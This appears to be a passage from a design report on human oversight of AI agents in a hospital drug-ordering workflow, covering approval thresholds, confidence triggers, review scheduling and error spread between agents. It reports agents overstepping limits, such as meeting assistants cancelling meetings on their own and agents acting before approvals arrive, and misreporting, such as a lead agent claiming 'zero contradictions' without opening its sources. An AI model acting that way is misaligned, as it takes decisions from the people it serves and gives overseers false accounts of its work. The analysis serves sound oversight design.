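Unlike a wrong order, an injury to a patient has no price that everyone would accept. The hospital can often avoid setting one by using the break-even loss. With the same illustrative numbers, approval is worthwhile if the avoidable harm is worse than losing $625. Nearly everyone would agree that a double dose of a heart drug meets this test, but they might well say that a switch between two brands of the same moisturiser does not.

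Designers can also leave money out and state how much review time it takes to catch one error. If p × d is 1.6%, the pharmacist catches one wrong substitution in about every 63 reviews, which take her a little over three hours. Clinicians and managers can then discuss whether that is a good use of her time without pricing an injury.

The calculation also ignores who bears the loss. When the hospital skips a review, it saves $10, but the patient takes the risk. And if a law or the hospital's own policy requires a person to decide, a low expected loss doesn't justify letting the agent do it.

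### Fixed tiers or triggers that respond to the case

Fixed risk tiers are the simplest way to apply these criteria. Before launch, designers assign each type of action to a tier, as Doshi and colleagues do with rules that block a tool call, allow it or require confirmation. A tester can check every tier, and the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But tiers are coarse. If all substitutions go to the pharmacist, a change of brand gets the same review as a change of strength. Exempting all cheap orders would let an unusual one through without review.

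A confidence trigger is meant to pick out the doubtful cases. If an agent's confidence were accurate, the probability of error would be one minus its confidence, and the system should ask whenever that exceeds c ÷ (d × L). This means asking when confidence is below 99.75% for the $5,000 order and below about 95.8% for the $300 order, so using a single threshold for all actions would be a mistake.

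The larger problem is that the reported confidence may be inaccurate. To check a figure such as 99.75%, the hospital would need thousands of cases with known answers. An agent that takes a vial's strength from an old catalogue page, as in the hazard analysis, has no reason to doubt the page and could report 99.9% confidence.

Disagreement among agents is another possible trigger. The hospital's three information-gathering agents do different jobs, so the hospital would have to add a second agent that converts doses independently. Suppose each agent gets 2% of conversions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.04% of cases, and the software could detect nearly all the errors as disagreements and send them to the pharmacist. But if both agents read the same catalogue, they could make the same mistake every time and never disagree. The second agent should therefore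 use a different source, and preferably a different model.

All these triggers raise false alarms, which become a problem when real errors are rare. Suppose 2 of 1,000 orders are wrong, and a trigger catches 80% of wrong orders but also flags 1% of correct ones. On average, it would catch 1.6 wrong orders and flag about ten correct ones, so roughly six in seven alarms would be false. Jarmak recommends fixed rules for anything software can check exactly, such as a missing approval, and a language model only for cases that need interpretation. This keeps the less predictable checks to a minimum, although Jarmak notes that this rules-first approach comes from one practitioner's account and that nobody has measured it independently.

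### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a system that uses such triggers for medical questions. It works as follows:

1. One agent chooses the medical roles that the case needs, such as pharmacist or cardiologist. Another assigns these roles to three tiers, with at most three agents in the first, two in the second and one in the third.
2. Each agent rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical. It also gives its confidence in that rating, its reasons, and whether the case should go up a tier.
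3. The case moves up if any agent in the tier, or the tier as a group, asks for escalation. The next tier can refuse and send the case back with feedback.
4. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the recommendation. The system can also ask for a human clinician.

Kim and colleagues compared this design with ten other methods on five benchmarks. The table gives four of the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. The "±" figures are the reported spread.

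| Benchmark | Best other method | Tiered system |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answers to difficult medical prompts | 60.6% ± 2.6 | 64.6% ± 3.8 |
| Multiple-choice questions on health and safety | 91.3% ± 1.8 | 92.0% ± 2.1 |
| Triage choices that match a stated value, such as fairness | 57.1% ± 1.7 | 62.0% ± 2.2 |
| Resistance to harmful requests that use images | 89.2% ± 1.9 | 90.3% ± 1.2 |

The triage result is the clearest improvement. Two of the other gains are smaller than the spread. The fifth benchmark is hard to interpret because the paper describes lower scores as safer but ranks higher scores as better.

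Removing the first tier's agents reduced safety more than removing those of either other tier, and putting the strongest models there worked almost as well as using them everywhere. This makes sense because a dangerous case that the first tier doesn't flag never reaches the others. Putting the weakest model first to save money therefore weakens the tier that the others depend on.

The second tier accepted 85% of the cases that the first tried to escalate, and the third accepted about 70% of those from the second. A case that both lower tiers wanted to escalate would therefore reach the third only about 60% of the time. Some refusals were probably right, but in the hospital, no agent should be able to stop another from sending a doubtful substitution to the pharmacist.

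Agents were typically more confident when the system requested human help than when it didn't. Kim and colleagues call this counterintuitive and explain that the system was responding to high stakes rather than doubt. It is less surprising because the score measures confidence in the risk rating, and an agent can have high confidence that a case is critical. A trigger that fired only on low confidence would have missed many of these cases.

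Six doctors also took part in a study of 20 triage cases. The system alone got 8 right (40%), and the doctors alone averaged 51.8%. With the doctors' feedback, the system got 12 right (60%). The feedback corrected four wrong answers and spoiled no right ones. This is encouraging but weak evidence that feedback helps, because if feedback were as likely to do harm as good, all four changes would still be improvements one time in sixteen.

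The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case had needed human oversight, with a reliability score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. They hardly agreed at all on how well the system had handled the safety risks (−0.10). Such disagreement makes a trigger hard to tune, because the hospital needs people to agree on which cases the system should have escalated. The study didn't measure how many dangerous cases the system failed to escalate, which a designer would need to know before relying on the trigger alone.

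The hospital would be safer if it used fixed tiers as a minimum and let triggers add checks but not remove them. An agent with low confidence could then send a cheap order to the officer, but high confidence would not let it skip the pharmacist's approval.

### Placing control points where failures happen

After designers choose which actions need human control, they still have to decide when a person should step in. Jarmak argues that control points belong on observed failure paths, at places where a person can still change the outcome. That rules out a check after an irreversible action, but even an earlier check can come late. For example, if the trouble usually starts when a coding agent expands its plan without telling anyone, waiting to review the finished code makes the problem harder to correct.

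Chen and colleagues likewise separate where a failure becomes visible from where its cause entered the system. A double dose noticed on the hospital ward may have begun with an old catalogue page. Software could reject outdated pages when the substitution agent reads them, before the pharmacist sees the request. A report from the ward would come too late for the first patient, but the hospital would learn from it where to put the next control point.

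This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Jarmak grades the supporting sources as indicating a direction, and none as strong. The advice is also hard to apply to new systems, which have no observed failures. The hospital has to decide where to check before any patient receives a double dose.

Jarmak argues that engineers can act before they know how common a failure is. They need to show that the failure is possible and serious, that the control acts on its cause, that they can limit or reverse the control, and that they can test it directly. The hospital's approval of substitutions meets these conditions.

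Almost any approval would pass this test, so the test can show that a control would work but not that it deserves three minutes of the pharmacist's time more than another control does. The hospital still needs a rough estimate of p. It could start with errors from the years when staff ordered drugs by hand, then run the agents on last year's shortages without letting them send anything. Neither source would reveal every new way agents can fail, so the first settings should be cautious.

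| Action | Starting rule | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading stock levels and prices | No approval | Wrong data that caused several bad orders |
| Ordering at least five times the usual quantity, counting recent orders | Officer approves | A long record of correct requests |
| Placing an ordinary order | No approval, except for a new supplier | A correction rate above break-even in a sample of orders |
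| Emailing a supplier | Software blocks patient data; officer can edit or delete the draft | Other confidential details in sent emails |
| Changing a substitution | Pharmacist approves | None for drugs where a wrong dose could do serious harm |

Jarmak recommends relaxing approvals for one type of action at a time, because a good record with orders doesn't show how well an agent handles substitutions. A practitioner's article that Jarmak cites proposes giving an agent more freedom once people approve about 95% of its requests unchanged, but it reports no measurements to support that threshold. The threshold could be far too low for the $5,000 order, where approval is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.25%. If every changed request contained a real error, the error rate would be 5%, twenty times as high.

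A strict standard requires a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.25%, the hospital would need about 1,200 orders in a row without an error. At ten such orders a day, that takes four months. If a mistake could cost $500,000, the hospital would need about 120,000 orders, which would take 33 years. Jarmak concludes that some actions should always require approval because experience can never justify removing it. For other actions, a record applies only to the system that produced it, so if the hospital changes the model behind its ordering agent in the third month, it has to start counting again.

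## Dividing limited reviewer time over a workflow

The hospital's pharmacist can review 20 of the 200 orders the ordering agent places each day. The expected-loss rule can't determine which 20 to review, because it compares each check with its own cost and not with the other checks she would have to skip. Under that rule, 30 substitutions could each warrant her review on the same day, which is 10 more than she has time for.

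Designers dividing a reviewer's time face two problems. They have to choose the points in a long, multi-stage task at which the reviewer reads the work so far, and decide which case the reviewer takes first when many short ones are waiting. Scheduling the checks on a long task doesn't determine the order of the waiting cases, so each problem needs its own method.

### Where to review one long task

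An order is too short to need a review schedule, so suppose an agent also drafts the hospital's winter supply plan in nine stages, one for each group of drugs, and the pharmacist has time to read the draft twice. This example and its figures are also invented.

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, model this kind of task. The person knows what the finished work should look like, but the agent starts with only part of that knowledge. At each review, she reads everything written so far, and the agent revises it, then continues with her feedback in mind. The best schedule minimizes the sum of the error left in the finished work and a penalty for the reviews. The error of a stage is the squared distance between what the agent produced and what she wanted.

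The model makes five assumptions:

- The agent's expected error grows with every stage it completes after a review.
- It grows at the same rate after an early review as after a late one.
- A review leaves a fixed fraction of the error in the stages written since the previous review.
- A later review costs more, because there is more to read.
- What the person wants from later stages does not depend on the agent's drafts of earlier ones.

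From these, Luo and Ding prove that in every optimal schedule, the gaps before successive reviews stay the same or get longer. They call this the nonuniformity principle. The first gap runs from the start of the task to the first review. The principle does not restrict the stretch after the last review.

For the supply plan, suppose the error is 1 in the first stage and rises by 1 with each stage, starting again at 1 after a review. A review halves the error in the stages it covers, and a review after stage *s* costs 0.5*s*. If the pharmacist reviews after stages 3 and 7, the first three stages keep half of 1 + 2 + 3, or 3, and the next four keep half of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, or 5. The last two stages get no review, so they keep their full error of 1 + 2 = 3. The total error is 11, and the two reviews cost 1.5 and 3.5.

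| Reviews after stages | Error left | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 and 6 | 12 | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 and 7 | 11 | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 and 8 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| No reviews | 45 | 0 | 45 |

Evenly spaced reviews after stages 3 and 6 come close to the best total but leave the last three stages unreviewed. Three of the schedules leave an error of 11, and the best of them is the one in which the reviewer reads the least, which is why the principle favours early reviews. Luo and Ding show that if reviews took no time, the gaps before them would differ by at most one stage.

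Another, more intuitive reason they give is that early feedback narrows what the agent might produce later. This is plausible, but the proof doesn't use it. Under the second assumption, the agent drifts just as fast after a review at stage 1 as after one at stage 7, so early feedback has no lasting benefit in the model.

The result therefore depends on the pharmacist reading the whole draft each time. Suppose she reads only the stages added since her last review, still counted at 0.5 per stage. Reviewing after stages 3 and 7 then gives the same total as reviewing after stages 4 and 7, 14.5, so putting the shorter gap first no longer helps. A screen that shows her only the new stages would save her time and also weaken the case for more frequent reviews at the start. She may still need to reread earlier stages if the agent has revised them.

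Luo and Ding also fix the number of reviews in advance and leave the choice of that number to future work. Their method finds the best places for two reviews even when fewer would be better. If the reading cost were 7 per stage instead of 0.5, the best places would be after stages 1 and 2, for a total cost of 50, but the total with no reviews would be only 45.

They suggest that putting the last review at the end is appealing in practice, because somebody then checks the finished product. For the supply plan, the other review would then belong after stage 4, and the total would rise from 16 to 19. The hospital might accept the increase if the plan goes straight to the wards.

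### What the experiments tested

Luo and Ding ran two experiments, each with ten stages and three reviews. In one, an agent wrote the related-work section for each of 40 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference. The agent started from the title and abstract and added a paragraph per stage. The reviewer could see the paper's actual related-work section. In the other, an agent built ten web pages section by section, and the reviewer had a design document that the agent couldn't see. Language models played every role, including the reviewer and the judge that scored the results from 1 to 10.

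The reviewer time for each review was counted as the length of the draft for the papers and as the stage number for the web pages. The "±" figures are standard errors.

| Reviews after stages | Papers: text read (tokens) | Papers: quality | Web pages: review cost | Web pages: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 6 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
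| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 10 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 14 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 15 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 24 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

Any review was much better than none. Timing made little difference to the papers' quality. The three schedules that included a late review scored within 0.05 of each other, but the reviewer read 60% more text when all the reviews came at the end than when they came after stages 1, 4 and 9.

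Timing mattered more for the web pages. Three late reviews produced worse pages than reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6, and cost more than twice as much. But progressively longer gaps between reviews did not guarantee a good result. Pages reviewed after stages 1, 4 and 9 scored lower than those reviewed on the nearly even schedule of 2, 5 and 8.

Luo and Ding present these results as support for the principle, but the test was weak. The "uniform" schedule of 2, 5 and 8 also satisfies the principle, because its gaps are 2, 3 and 3. Of the five schedules with reviews, only 7, 8 and 9 breaks it, and that schedule is extreme because the agent works through seven stages before the first review. The experiments are evidence against leaving every review to the end, but they don't show that the gaps should grow. They also don't account for the fatigue and time pressure a pharmacist faces, because a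 language model reviewed the drafts.

### Irreversible steps and parallel branches

In the model, the agent can always go back and improve an earlier stage. But if stage 5 of the supply plan commits the hospital to a contract, a review after stage 7 comes too late to change it. The pharmacist therefore has to use one of her two reviews on stage 5, before the contract goes out. The best total is then 18, for example with reviews after stages 5 and 7. The gaps would be 5 and 2, which is the opposite of the principle, but a total that is 2 worse is a small loss if a wrong contract is serious.

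The model also gives every stage equal weight. An error of 2 in the stage on heart drugs counts the same as one in the stage on skin creams. A designer should first place reviews before the most dangerous steps, and use the principle only to divide the remaining review time.

Parallel work causes a different problem, because the model measures time as the number of stages since the last review. If the pharmacist reviews the substitution agent's results, the stock and supplier agents continue to drift, so no single count applies to the whole system. The agents' results also change what the hospital needs, but the model assumes that later requirements don't depend on earlier drafts. For example, if the supplier agent finds more of the usual drug, the hospital may not need a substitute.

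### Which waiting question to answer first

Most of the pharmacist's work is a queue of short cases from several agents. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study such a queue, in which each agent lacks one piece of information. In every period, an agent can search the records for that information, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimise the total burden of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

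Scoring each question, perhaps by urgency, and having the person answer the highest first does not always give the best order. Wang and colleagues prove this for any score based only on a task's own features. Their proof is a small example with three tasks, presented here as questions for the pharmacist.

| Question | Cost of delay per period | Chance that the agent finds the answer itself |
|---|---|---|
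| A: Which strength of a heart drug does intensive care use? | 4 | 75% |
| B: Can a ward use a different pack size? | 1 | 10% |
| C: Does a clinic still want a discontinued cream? | 0.5 | 0% |

She is always available, and the agents have no other work. One search costs 0.01 and shows whether the records contain the answer. Asking and answering a question costs 0.10.

Suppose only A and B are waiting. If the reviewer answers A first, the delay in the first period costs 5, A's question costs 0.10 and B's search costs 0.01. The search has a 90% chance of failing, in which case B costs another 1.10 in the next period. The expected total cost is 6.10. If she answers B first while A's agent searches, the total is 6.135, so she should answer A first.

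When C joins the queue, answering B first becomes better than answering A first (7.36 against 7.65, where lower is better). Only the reviewer can answer C, and she will almost certainly have to answer B, so time spent on A keeps B and C waiting. If she starts with B, there is a 75% chance that A's agent finds its own answer and she can go straight to C.

A score based only on each task's own features would be the same in both queues, so it could not rank A above B in the first queue and B above A in the second, as required.

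This matters less for approvals than for questions, because an agent can look up the strength that intensive care uses but can't find the pharmacist's approval in old records. Wang and colleagues show that when no search can succeed and the agents have no other work left, the person should first take the task for which delay would do the most harm. The hospital can therefore sort its substitution requests by urgency, using the hours of stock left and the harm a shortage would cause. It needs a more complex method only when agents could answer some of the questions themselves.

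### Putting a price on the person's attention

The number of combinations grows so fast that exact solutions are practical only for small queues, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation. They first calculate the penalty for each task if it had a person to itself, then the penalty for each pair of tasks if they shared one person. The difference is the penalty added by sharing. For example, suppose two tasks need an answer from the same person, who is available half the time, and each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a penalty of 2. The software adds up these added penalties and chooses the step with the lowest estimated total.

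On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method cost 0.07% more than the best possible policy on average and 1.87% more in the worst case. It saved 18% compared with always asking the most urgent question and 29% compared with letting each agent search once before it asked. A simpler method, which chose the best step for each task but ignored the effect on the others, cost 1.24% more than the best possible policy on average but 21% more in the worst case. With so few tasks, most of the saving came from choosing well between searching and asking. The prices became more useful as the queue grew, and with 48 tasks they saved 12% compared with the simpler method.

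A test with language-model agents resembles the hospital's situation. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver in time, but didn't know the deadline. It could search a packet of documents, some of them misleading, or ask a scripted "manager" who always answered correctly. When searching was expensive and the manager was available a quarter of the time, pricing the manager's attention saved 11% on average compared with ignoring the other tasks. The saving varied widely across ten sets of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27%. When searching was still expensive but the manager was always available, pricing saved nothing because every agent asked the manager.

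An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner. If it also has to calculate delivery costs, it can send its question and do the calculation while it waits, whereas searching for the answer itself would delay the calculation. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, adding one unit of other work raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw a question once they found the answer also gave the person more to answer, because agents lost less by asking early, though the total cost fell slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55. The hospital would have to be careful about accepting more questions for a lower total cost, because the pharmacist can do only 20 reviews and the model treats her time as one more cost rather than a fixed limit.

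The method also needs estimates of how often she is available and how often searches succeed. When Wang and colleagues underestimated her availability by 20 percentage points, the method did slightly worse on average than the one that ignored the other tasks, and its worst result was 10% above the optimum. The model does not include people who answer several questions in one sitting, such as a pharmacist who checks her queue twice a day.

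### Ask, wait, postpone or act

In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent keeps its question open until the person answers or a search succeeds, and never acts on a guess. Sometimes, though, waiting does more damage than a wrong decision would.

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe proposed transfer-of-control strategies, which set out in advance who holds a decision, for how long, and what happens next. The agent can ask a person, wait for a certain time, postpone the deadline to give the person longer, or take the decision back and act. Wang and colleagues describe these transfers as revisable and note that the calculation accounts for uncertain response times and effects on the rest of the team.

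The idea came from problems with software assistants that handled meetings for the researchers' own group. The early assistants learned from their users' past choices when to decide alone, and they also acted if a user didn't answer in time. One cancelled a meeting with a director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly meeting when its user missed the time limit. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It followed its learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to the others waiting.

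The hospital can compare such strategies with simple arithmetic. Suppose the ordering agent wants to place an order with $5,000 at stake. The expected loss is $100 if nobody checks the order and $20 if the procurement officer does. Delay costs $20 an hour. Half the time she answers after an hour, and otherwise she is away until the next morning, 16 hours after the request. For $30, the supplier will hold the stock overnight, and delay then costs nothing more.

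| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act at once | $100 |
| Ask and wait until she answers | $190 |
| Ask, wait an hour, then act | $80 |
| Ask, wait an hour, then pay the supplier to hold the stock | $55 |

Asking with no time limit is the worst choice here, even though her check is worth far more than an hour's delay. The last strategy is cheapest because postponing reduces the cost of waiting and keeps the decision with her. If the supplier charged more than $80, the agent should act after the first hour instead.

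The hospital's rule for substitutions, which brings in the deputy when the pharmacist doesn't decide in time, is already a strategy of this kind, except that it doesn't let the agent act alone. The hospital should also limit how often an agent may postpone a decision. Otherwise the agent could keep delaying an order until a ward runs out, like the assistant that kept moving a meeting by five minutes.

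### How much review a reliability target takes

So far, the amount of review time has been fixed. A hospital could also start from the reliability it wants and calculate how much review that requires. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a procedure for this, called READY. In its simplest form, it uses a confidence trigger: a person reviews only the finished cases in which the agent's stated confidence is below a threshold. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

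R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where

- c is the share of cases the software accepts without review
- a is the share of those that are correct
- h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct.

The designer uses half of the test cases to choose the threshold that meets the target with the least review, then checks that threshold on the other half. The lower end of the estimate must reach the target, not just the average.

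Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 750 clinical audits with 16 AI systems. In a typical audit, the system had to read a patient's record and decide whether the patient's kidneys had been injured within 48 hours of a scan. On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach 76% reliability, a person had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so fewer reviews went to cases that were already correct.

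These results are discouraging for a pharmacist who can review only 10% of orders. The systems that met the 76% target sent at least 21.3% of cases to review. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% and averaged 76.2%, but it failed because the lower end of its estimate was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence levels, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person. Ordinary drug orders are probably easier than clinical audits, but a hospital shouldn't assume that reviewing one case in ten will be enough.

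Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct, but nobody in the study reviewed any cases. Under this assumption, review could not raise total accuracy above 90%, because the cases accepted without review were never more than 90% correct at any threshold they observed. Even to reach 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person.

The assumption about reviewer accuracy matters most for systems that depend heavily on review. If reviewers resolved only 80% of their cases correctly, the estimated reliability of the arrangement with Claude Sonnet 5 would fall from 85.6% to 82.6%. For Kimi-K2.7-Code, which sent 67.7% of cases to a person, it would fall from 86.0% to 79.2%. Three of the 15 arrangements that met the target would then miss it. The reviewer's accuracy may also depend on the threshold. A low threshold sends her only the cases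 the agent doubts most, which may be the hardest, while a high threshold sends her so many that she could tire and make more mistakes. The hospital should therefore measure her accuracy at the workload it plans to give her.

The formula also shows that review helps only on cases where the reviewer does better than the agent, and can do harm on others. Suppose the ordering agent gets 98% of ordinary orders right, but a hurried reviewer leaves only 90% of them right because she sometimes changes a correct order to a wrong one. Reviewing more of these orders then lowers the share that end up right.

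### Two systems in practice

Designers of long-running agent systems have placed reviews without such calculations. *MarkovSim*, by Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), describes a system that builds engineering simulations, such as a model of how a beam bends under load. An engineer must approve the description of the problem, and then the plan, before any building starts. The agent then works mostly alone, consulting the engineer when it is uncertain, when a decision is important enough to need engineering judgement, or when it has failed at the same step a set number of times.

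Lei and colleagues' system combines fixed approvals at the start with escalation later. It is meant to let the engineer catch a wrong modelling choice before the agent builds many steps on it. In 18 runs on six test problems, the system stopped for review 134 times, or about seven times a run, while the building phase alone took hundreds of calls to the language model. The reviewer approved the work in 107 of these reviews (79.9%) and corrected it in the other 27. All the corrections concerned what the engineer wanted to model, such as the direction of a load, and none concerned the software.

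The "engineer" was another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the rate of one correction in every five reviews may not show that a human reviewer's time would be well spent. The corrections also clustered by problem. One problem needed none in three runs, while another needed three or four in every run. A fixed allowance of seven reviews per run would have wasted time on the first problem and perhaps been too little for the second.

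Sixteen of the 18 runs gave an acceptable answer. In one of the two failures, a stress value had the wrong sign, and both the automatic checks and the reviewer missed it. In the other, two steps used mismatched units, and nobody noticed until the model was almost complete. The attempted repair then damaged the model and ended the run. This failure casts doubt on Luo and Ding's assumption that a review removes the same fraction of error however long the agent has worked. Some mistakes become harder to repair as more work builds on them. This is another reason to review early, and Luo and Ding's model leaves it out.

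*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement at Meta. An agent looks for improvements to the models that rank advertisements. It proposes ideas, plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results and records what it learned for later use. Between each stage and the next, an engineer can approve the work, ask for changes or end the session.

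The boundaries are good places to stop because they come before the agent commits resources or passes on its conclusions. An engineer can catch a faulty code change before an expensive training run starts, and a faulty evaluation before it becomes the basis of a proposal. But the stages differ greatly in length and risk. Training can take hours, while a list of ideas takes a few minutes to read, and the agent may plan and test several times in one session. Gao and colleagues report that engineers completed several times as many experiments per week as they did by hand, which suggests that the reviews were not a serious bottleneck, but the figure doesn't show which reviews caught problems.

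The hospital could copy the rule for its winter supply plan and review every stage. The plan has nine stages, so a pharmacist would have to read the growing draft nine times. She could not fit this into the one hour a day she has for all her reviews. Reviewing the daily orders at every boundary would be impossible.

### Leaving room in the pharmacist's day

Requests also arrive unevenly. The hospital could set its triggers so that the pharmacist receives an average of 20 requests a day, the most she has time to review. But if requests arrive independently of each other, she will receive more than 20 on about 44% of days, and the cases left over will add to the next day's queue. With an average of 15, she would receive more than 20 on only about 8% of days.

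The designers can reduce the pharmacist's average workload by letting software settle cases with a clear answer, or by giving agents better records to search. On quiet days, she can use her spare review time to check a random sample of ordinary orders. But requests will sometimes arrive together. When a factory closes, dozens of drugs may need substitutes on the same morning, and she can't make 40 urgent decisions in one hour, however she prioritizes them. The hospital needs a second pharmacist on call for such days.

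## Control points for agents that work in parallel and share information

Agents that work at the same time and use each other's results create problems that rarely arise with a single agent working step by step. They copy errors from one another. If half of the pharmacist's 40 urgent requests on the morning a factory closes depend on the same wrong entry in the hospital's shared record, she can read each request carefully and still approve the same mistake 20 times. Actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. Agents keep working while a person decides, and the facts behind an approval can change before the approved action takes effect.

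### Errors that spread from agent to agent

In the mistake from the hazard analysis, the substitution agent relies on an old catalogue page and records a 10 mg vial as 5 mg. The supplier agent adds a price for "5 mg vials" to the entry, and the stock agent uses the same strength to work out how many days the vials will last. By the time the ordering agent reads the record, three agents have used the figure, so it looks well supported even though its only source is the old catalogue page.

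Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how much a factual error lowers the accuracy of a team of agents. They gave teams questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, planted an error, and compared the answers with those from unaltered runs. They tested six ways of organising a team, including a chain, a vote and a debate, with three models from the Qwen family. An error in the input that all the agents shared lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

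The largest model was the most accurate when the shared input was correct, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the input was wrong. The size of the drop also depended on how the team was organised. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a densely connected team, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that worked in rounds of feedback.

These results favour checking information that many agents read. But the smaller figure is little reassurance for the hospital, because the other agents in the experiment had a correct copy of the input and could outweigh the one that didn't. The hospital's three agents do different jobs, and only the substitution agent looks up the strength, so no other agent has a correct value that could outweigh its mistake.

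In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single error, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, through six common frameworks for building agent teams. In five of the six, every agent had adopted the error by the end, even in teams with reviewer or quality-assurance roles. The notice was part of the first agent's instructions, which gave it more authority than an ordinary mistake would have, so the experiment is better evidence of how errors spread than of how often they spread.

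Their model explains why repetition matters. If *n* colleagues repeat a false claim and each has a chance β of convincing an agent in one round, the agent adopts the claim with probability

1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

For teams without a central agent, Xie and colleagues estimated β, the probability that an agent accepts a claim from one other agent, at 0.37. At that rate, an agent that receives the claim from three others would accept it 75% of the time. The three repetitions count as three attempts even when they all come from the same catalogue page.

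More agents don't necessarily help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents share mistakes when they share a source or a model, and that they also drift towards whatever the others seem to agree on. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that in software development, extra reviewing agents cannot remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete documents.

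### What the failure catalogues found

The best-known catalogue of such failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and Pan (2025) published with a language-model tool for labelling runs. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks. Its 14 types of failure fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the finished task. Some of the runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so MAST's categories are now more useful than its failure rates.

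*MASIF* (2026) kept 1,048 of those runs, added 780 newer ones from web research, and looked for what it calls implicit failures during each run. A language model labelled 383 in 165 runs of one system and a single failure in 42 runs of another. Two people then rechecked 45 runs and found 21 failures that the model had missed, but only five of these were found by both. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect an automatic monitor, or one person reading logs, to find every bad entry.

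*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) used much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and examined more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. The agents had private files, worked for different people or organisations, and could communicate only by message. The paper identifies 20 types of failure. No agent in any run returned to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim, and checks took place only where the system's rules forced them. One lead agent accepted quotations from another agent and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four.

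Much of this analysis relied on automatic tagging, with people verifying the important cases, so it may have missed exceptions. The setting also differs from the hospital, where all the agents serve one organisation. Deliberate deception is less of a concern there, but an honest mistake could go unchecked in the same way.

### Actions that are harmless separately

At 10:00 the ordering agent asks to cancel a delivery of the usual drug because the record lists a replacement. The procurement officer agrees, since the replacement is cheaper. At 10:05 the pharmacist refuses the replacement because her screen, which loaded at 09:55, still shows the delivery on its way. Both decisions are sensible given what each person knows, but together they leave the ward without either drug.

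A control point at each action doesn't prevent this, because each person sees only one of the two decisions. The hospital also can't ask people to compare every pair of actions, since 200 orders alone make 19,900 pairs. But ordinary software can calculate how much of each drug the wards would have if every pending and approved action went ahead. If the result is less than one day's stock, the software can send the officer and the pharmacist a single request that shows both decisions.

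Emails can also cause harm in combination. Suppose one email asks the price of a drug for a very rare disease, and another arranges delivery of the drug to a small village clinic. Neither contains a patient's name, so a filter for names lets both through. A supplier who receives both may be able to work out who the patient is. To catch this, the software has to check each new draft together with what the supplier has already received.

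### Work that continues while a decision is pending

The pharmacist may take up to four hours to decide on a substitution. In that time, the ordering agent could order the replacement, email the supplier about delivery, and give the stock agent a new forecast. If the pharmacist then refuses, the old entry will still be in place, but other results will already be based on the new drug.

Shekkizhar and colleagues saw lead agents submit their final work before their teammates had replied, and this happened more often in larger teams. The agents' software couldn't distinguish a pending reply from a stalled conversation. An ordering agent with the same problem might treat the pharmacist's silence as permission.

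Xie and colleagues report that an error had affected 1.0 round of output on average when it was corrected at step 2 of the work, 2.9 rounds at step 4, and 3.9 at step 6. They take this as evidence that late corrections take more work. That is probably true, but they measured only how much output the error had affected, not how hard it was to repair.

The hospital could stop all its agents until she decides, but then orders for unrelated drugs would wait too. The workflow graph offers a narrower option, which is to hold only the steps that depend on the pending entry:

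> While a substitution awaits a decision, the system shall hold every order and email that uses the proposed drug. Agents may draft these orders and emails. If the pharmacist refuses, the system shall delete the drafts and mark every entry in the shared record that used the proposal.

This works only if the record lists the entries each result used. Without that history, the software can't identify which forecast assumed the new drug.

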